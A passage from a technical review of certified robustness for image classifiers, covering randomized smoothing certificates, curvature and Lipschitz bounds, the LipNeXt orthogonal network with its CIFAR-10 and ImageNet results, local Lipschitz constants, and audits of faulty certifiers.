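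An l1 certificate uses the first two norms. Mohapatra and colleagues used these estimators with 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. They reused existing smoothed networks, so any difference comes from the certificate, not training.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose substantially for l1 perturbations and for l2 perturbations restricted to the red colour channel, but only marginally for general l2 perturbations. The reported gain in l-infinity, obtained with 4 million samples, was also small. Smoothing with uniform instead of Gaussian noise still certifies larger l1 radii, but it does poorly in l2. The new method is therefore most useful for a single classifier that has to withstand several kinds of perturbation.

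In principle, higher derivatives could improve the certificates much more. A Gaussian-smoothed score equals its Taylor series everywhere, so all the derivatives at x together determine the score at every other point, and therefore the exact region in which p stays above 1/2. Earlier work showed that certificates based on p alone cannot reach large l-infinity radii in high dimensions while keeping good accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that this limit does not apply to certificates that use derivatives. They leave open how to estimate so many derivatives, when estimating even the first takes a lot of computation.

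### Probing with several noise levels

Certification can also use information about the base network other than its derivatives. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the network's outputs under several noise distributions. The classifier still uses one distribution, so its accuracy does not change, and only the certification procedure uses the others.

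They argue that a certificate based on a single distribution cannot detect whether the base network's boundary is flat or sharply bent, which is a separate property from the curvature of the score. They consider uniform noise in a ball and a wrong class that fills a cone with its tip at the input, and prove that the certificate falls further below the best possible one as the cone narrows. In high dimensions, the certificate may guarantee nothing even though no small perturbation can change the answer.

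With uniform noise, the single-distribution certificate cannot be optimal if the probability of the correct answer rises when the ball of noise grows slightly. Ettedgui and colleagues tested for this rise in networks that other researchers had trained with uniform noise, and found it for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The test does not measure how much larger the certified radius could be.

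They also prove that enough noise distributions can approximate the best possible certificate as closely as desired, but their construction needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with d. Finding the worst-case boundary that fits all the measurements is also a hard optimisation problem, and they did not implement the method. They suggest training base networks to have sharply curved boundaries, the opposite of what a curvature penalty aims for, because the new certificates would gain most there.

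### Smoothing a Lipschitz network

The worst-case base networks described above all jump from A to B at a boundary. A base network with a known Lipschitz constant cannot jump, which should allow a larger radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a certificate from this idea by smoothing the network's class probability, which varies continuously between 0 and 1, instead of its yes-or-no answer.

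If that probability has Lipschitz constant L, the worst case is a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) then has a Lipschitz constant below 1/s. In their example, L is 4 and s is 0.12. Near the boundary, where p is close to 1/2, the constant falls from 8.3 to 7.0, which makes the radius about 18% larger. The advantage disappears as p approaches 1 or as the noise becomes wide compared with the ramp.

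A base network with Lipschitz constant L can also lower the curvature constant. A calculation like the one for 0.484/s² gives K ≤ 0.80L/s, which is the smaller bound when L is below about 0.61/s. In the example, it reduces K from 33.6 to 26.6.

The certificate depends on a proven value of L, but ordinary deep networks do not have a useful one. The table shows Delattre and colleagues' figures for ResNet-110, an ordinary network, and LiResNet, whose design limits its Lipschitz constant. They estimated the local constants by gradient ascent near the images.

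| Network | Noise in training | Estimated local constant | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |
| LiResNet | none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

Training with noise makes both networks much smoother by the local estimate, but the product bound for ResNet-110 remains useless. That bound is 9.7 billion, and a ramp with that slope is practically a jump, so the radius is no larger than the standard one. For LiResNet, the product bound is 6, which would still increase the radius by about 8% near the boundary when s is 0.12.

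In their CIFAR-10 test, Delattre and colleagues used estimated constants instead. The resulting radii came much closer to the robustness they measured with PGD attacks, which suggests that part of the gap between certified and measured robustness comes from ignoring the base network's smoothness. But as with CLEVER, an estimated constant cannot guarantee a radius, and they present the result as an approximation. They also caution that attacking the smoothed classifier directly would probably have shown lower robustness.

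Their other contribution is a proven one and reduces the sampling cost with many classes. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, the radius

(s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can be positive even if p₁ is below 1/2. With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.2 it is 0.36s, while the standard radius certifies nothing. The difficulty is that any class might be the true runner-up, so on ImageNet the permitted failure probability has to cover 1,000 confidence bounds. Delattre and colleagues use a first batch of 100 samples to merge the unlikely classes into one group, which usually leaves between three and five bounds. On ImageNet with 10,000 samples per image, this did nearly as well as the better of the two older methods at both small and large radii, with no additional forward passes.

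Gradient information would complicate this shortcut. As with other curvature certificates, the runner-up may not have the smallest radius, so the procedure would also have to estimate a gradient norm for each of the remaining classes. Levine and colleagues warn that this may take too much computation when there are many classes.

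## Lipschitz certificates on large networks as the standard of comparison

The largest networks with deterministic certificates are 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Because they are 1-Lipschitz, the margin alone gives the certified radius, without gradient information or random noise. On CIFAR-10, the best of them certifies 82% of test images at an l2 radius of 36/255. The best curvature-based result from Entesari and colleagues at that radius is 52%, although much of the gap comes from network size and training data.

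### Why the product bound works for orthogonal layers

The product bound is usually loose because the layers' directions of greatest stretch seldom line up. Alignment doesn't matter if the layers are orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length. For a hundred orthogonal matrices in a row, the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both 1. Activations such as ReLU can still make the bound loose, because ReLU shrinks distances by mapping all negative values to zero. 1-Lipschitz networks therefore often use activations that only reorder values or flip their signs.

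Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 on the same image. A large margin therefore does not ensure robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also small.

Training can enforce the constraint through the loss, the layers or the optimiser. A penalty in the loss pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality but usually leaves them slightly short of it. A formula inside each layer can convert unconstrained parameters into valid weights, as the SLL layers do. An optimiser can also be designed to move only between orthogonal matrices. The layer formula adds computation to every training step, but for most methods the finished weights can be stored and reused at test time.

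Certifying an image then takes one forward pass. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a curvature certificate would also need 999 margin gradients per image.

### How LipNeXt works

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to billions of parameters. They train orthogonal matrices directly, without a formula or a penalty. For an orthogonal matrix X, each training step is

X → X exp(A)

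where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that its transpose is −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal too.

Computing the exponential exactly takes too long, but the steps are small enough for a short series to approximate it. When the norm of A is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2. This lengthens a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. Larger steps need one or two more terms. To stop the errors from accumulating, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

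The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, which most image classifiers do with convolutions. LipNeXt instead shifts some channels by one pixel. A sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and the rest stay in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift, so information can spread further with every block. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels lowers it to 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about where features were.

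Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The printed proof has a gap, and the theorem fails on tiny images. On a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (1/3, −2/3, −2/3) also preserves all distances. The theorem holds when the image is at least about twice as wide as the kernel, as it normally is.

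Each block ends with another orthogonal matrix, a bias and the activation β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Nearly all the parameters are in two square matrices per block, so a network of 32 blocks has about 64 million parameters with 1,024 channels and about a billion with 4,096.

### Clean and certified accuracy

The table compares LipNeXt with AOL (2022), SLL (2023), and BRONet, a convolutional design from 2025. Tiny-ImageNet is a low-resolution subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. Some networks also trained on images produced by a diffusion model. All accuracies are percentages.

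| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
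| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

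LipNeXt leads at most radii, but AOL and SLL both have higher figures at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 without generated images. The paper lists AOL as the only exception.

A larger network doesn't always certify more images. Without generated training images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised the larger network's certified accuracy at this radius from 43.3% to 54.9%, and BRONet gained almost the same amount. At this radius, the extra data matters far more than the choice between these two architectures.

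On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for test radii of 36/255 and 1. The training loss favours networks that reach a target radius of 1.5 times the test radius on each image, and a larger target lowers clean accuracy. LiResNet, the oldest design in the next table, estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and penalises the product of these estimates.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
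|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 5.3 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 10.5 | 49.3 | 37.6 | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | not reported | 52.3 | 40.7 | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 8.9 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 17.8 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The times are for a machine with eight H100 graphics cards. The billion-parameter LipNeXt trains slightly faster than BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, partly because LipNeXt can use 16-bit arithmetic. Despite its size, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy at 36/255 only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images.

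In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, widening a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a 2,048-channel network from 8 to 64 blocks raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 blocks did no better. Extra depth would loosen a curvature certificate, but it didn't loosen this one, because the Lipschitz bound is still 1 at 128 blocks.

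### No curvature constant for LipNeXt

A curvature certificate cannot be applied to LipNeXt, because the network's gradient has no Lipschitz constant. Its activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of some channels, and the slope of the absolute value jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. MinMax, a common activation in 1-Lipschitz networks that sorts pairs of values, has the same problem. Hu and colleagues prove that it equals β-Abs on half the channels, with a rotation before and after. LipNeXt's final pooling layer is another obstacle, because it takes the l2 norm of each channel over all positions, and the gradient of a norm can change arbitrarily fast near zero.

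A smooth activation would loosen the Lipschitz bound. An activation on a single value preserves distances exactly only if its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere. A continuous slope cannot jump between the two, so the only smooth activations that do this are straight lines.

Suppose the activation were √(x² + s²), a rounded absolute value whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1/s. With 32 orthogonal layers, the recursion of Entesari and colleagues gives K = 32/s. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 1, K must be below about 14 for the curvature certificate to reach a radius of 36/255 on an image that the Lipschitz certificate misses, so s must be at least 2.3. The activation would then be almost flat for values much smaller than 2.3, and most of the features are probably that small.

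LipNeXt's blocks also preserve the length of the gradient during backpropagation, whereas a curvature certificate gains most when the gradient is short. The gradient can still shrink before the blocks, where the network expands three colour channels to 1,024 or more.

### Beside the curvature results on CIFAR-10

The highest certified accuracies that Entesari and colleagues report at the three radii are 52.1%, 40.8% and 31.6%. The smallest LipNeXt, trained without generated images, reaches 71.2%, 59.2% and 45.9%. It has 64 million parameters, while the curvature results, from 2024, come from networks with 4 million parameters at the two smaller radii and 1 million at the largest.

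A better certificate could not close the gap with LipNeXt at radius 36/255. The network that scored 52.1% classifies only 62.1% of unperturbed images correctly, so even knowing the exact distance from every image to the decision boundary would leave it 9 points behind.

At every radius, the SLL network with 236 million parameters has a certified accuracy about 20 percentage points higher than the unpenalised SLL network with 1 million parameters in the 2024 experiments. The curvature penalty and certificate raised the smaller network's certified accuracy by at most 5.1 points. The two SLL networks differ in more than size, so the 20-point gap is only a rough estimate of the effect of size.

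The differences are smaller among correctly classified images. At 108/255, the small SLL network with the curvature penalty certifies 59% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 56% for the smallest LipNeXt and 68% for AOL. This measure favours less accurate networks, because the images they get right are probably easier. Still, the small network's low certified accuracy may be due more to its classification errors than to its certificate.

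A fair test would train two large networks of the same size on the same images, one for each type of certificate. The curvature network would need smooth activations, while the Lipschitz network could use whichever activation worked best. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Entesari and colleagues report such a test.

### Tighter local constants for ordinary networks

LipNeXt gets its small Lipschitz constant from a special architecture. An ordinary network can instead use Xu's local Lipschitz constants. Like a curvature certificate, they use local information, but they need no bound on how fast the gradient changes, so they also work with ReLU.

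At each layer, the method bounds how far each neuron's input can move from its value at the centre of a ball around the image, which limits the neuron's slope. It then solves a small semidefinite program, involving only two neighbouring weight matrices, to update a matrix that summarises all the layers so far. The method uses this matrix to bound the neurons in the next layer and, at the last layer, to compute a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

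The computation in Xu's method grows linearly with depth. LipSDP solves one large program for the whole network, so it becomes impractical at much smaller depths. Xu's method has three versions. The one with the tightest bound optimises a separate number for every neuron, a faster one uses one number per layer, and the fastest replaces the program with a formula and takes almost no time.

The largest tests used randomly generated networks with 5 inputs, 2 outputs, 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 neurons per layer, with a time limit of one hour. LipSDP could not finish in time unless the network was split into ten-layer pieces. On a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, Xu's tightest version gave a bound more than ten million times smaller than the one from LipSDP with splitting.

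The improvement can be this large because the output of some random networks hardly changes within the ball. In a 30-layer example, the product of the layer norms was 31 billion, while the gradient at the centre had a norm of 0.0015. The tightest version dropped close to the gradient norm once the radius of the ball was 1/25.

The gain on a trained network was much smaller. Xu tested an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The product of its layer norms was 236. Over 20 test images, the mean certified radius from local constants was 6.14 times the mean radius from this product. Some of this gain may come from the semidefinite program, because Xu did not compare the local constants with a tight global constant.

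The largest ball in the MNIST test had a radius of 0.5, so these constants cannot certify anything beyond that distance. The four-layer networks that Singla and Feizi trained with a curvature penalty had mean certified radii above 1 on the same dataset. Because the training differed and Xu's 0.5 limit was set in advance, the figures do not show which method is better.

For the tanh curve at x = 2, the global Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 0.96, the local Lipschitz certificate gives 1.38, and the curvature certificate with a global K gives 1.49. The slope is steepest at the end of the interval nearest zero, so the local Lipschitz constant rises as the interval widens, and 1.38 is the largest radius it can certify within its own interval. The local certificate uses the steepest slope in the interval all the way to the boundary, whereas the curvature certificate has the slope increase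 gradually.

A local constant also has to be computed separately for each image and each radius. Certifying 10,000 images at the eight radii in Xu's test would take 80,000 runs, while a global constant takes one. The number of runs matters less for the fastest version, which also gives the loosest bounds.

Two of the printed slope formulas are wrong. For a tanh neuron with inputs between −1 and 1, the printed formula gives a maximum slope of 0.42, but the true maximum is 1, at zero. The ELU formula omits the exponential for negative inputs, so its lower limit on the slope is too high. Both errors can make the Lipschitz constant too small. If the program uses the printed ELU formula, the results for the MNIST network and the largest random networks are not proven bounds.

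### Rounding errors and faulty certifiers

A program can also produce invalid certificates even when the mathematics behind it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in GloRo, a widely known Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although a larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. Stopping power iteration too early is a common source of such errors. Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, avoids them because it approaches the norm from above.

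Brau and colleagues also caution that, because LipNeXt uses reduced precision, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Training uses the 16-bit format bfloat16, which can round a number by up to 0.4%, far more than the error from truncating the matrix exponential. A certificate that holds for the program as it runs would need to account for this rounding.

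### Curvature in the 2026 reviews

Brau and colleagues' tutorial covers ten years of Lipschitz-bounded networks but does not discuss curvature or other higher-order certificates. The closest topic is signed distance classifiers, which address the same weakness of the Lipschitz certificate in another way. They are designed so that the score's gradient has length exactly 1 near the boundary. The score there equals the distance to the boundary, so the ordinary Lipschitz certificate is exact and curvature information could not improve it.

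The outline of the review by Luo and colleagues has headings for the theory of Lipschitz radii, global bounds, local bounds and language models, but not for curvature. This is partly because the review is about networks that can be certified with a single forward pass.
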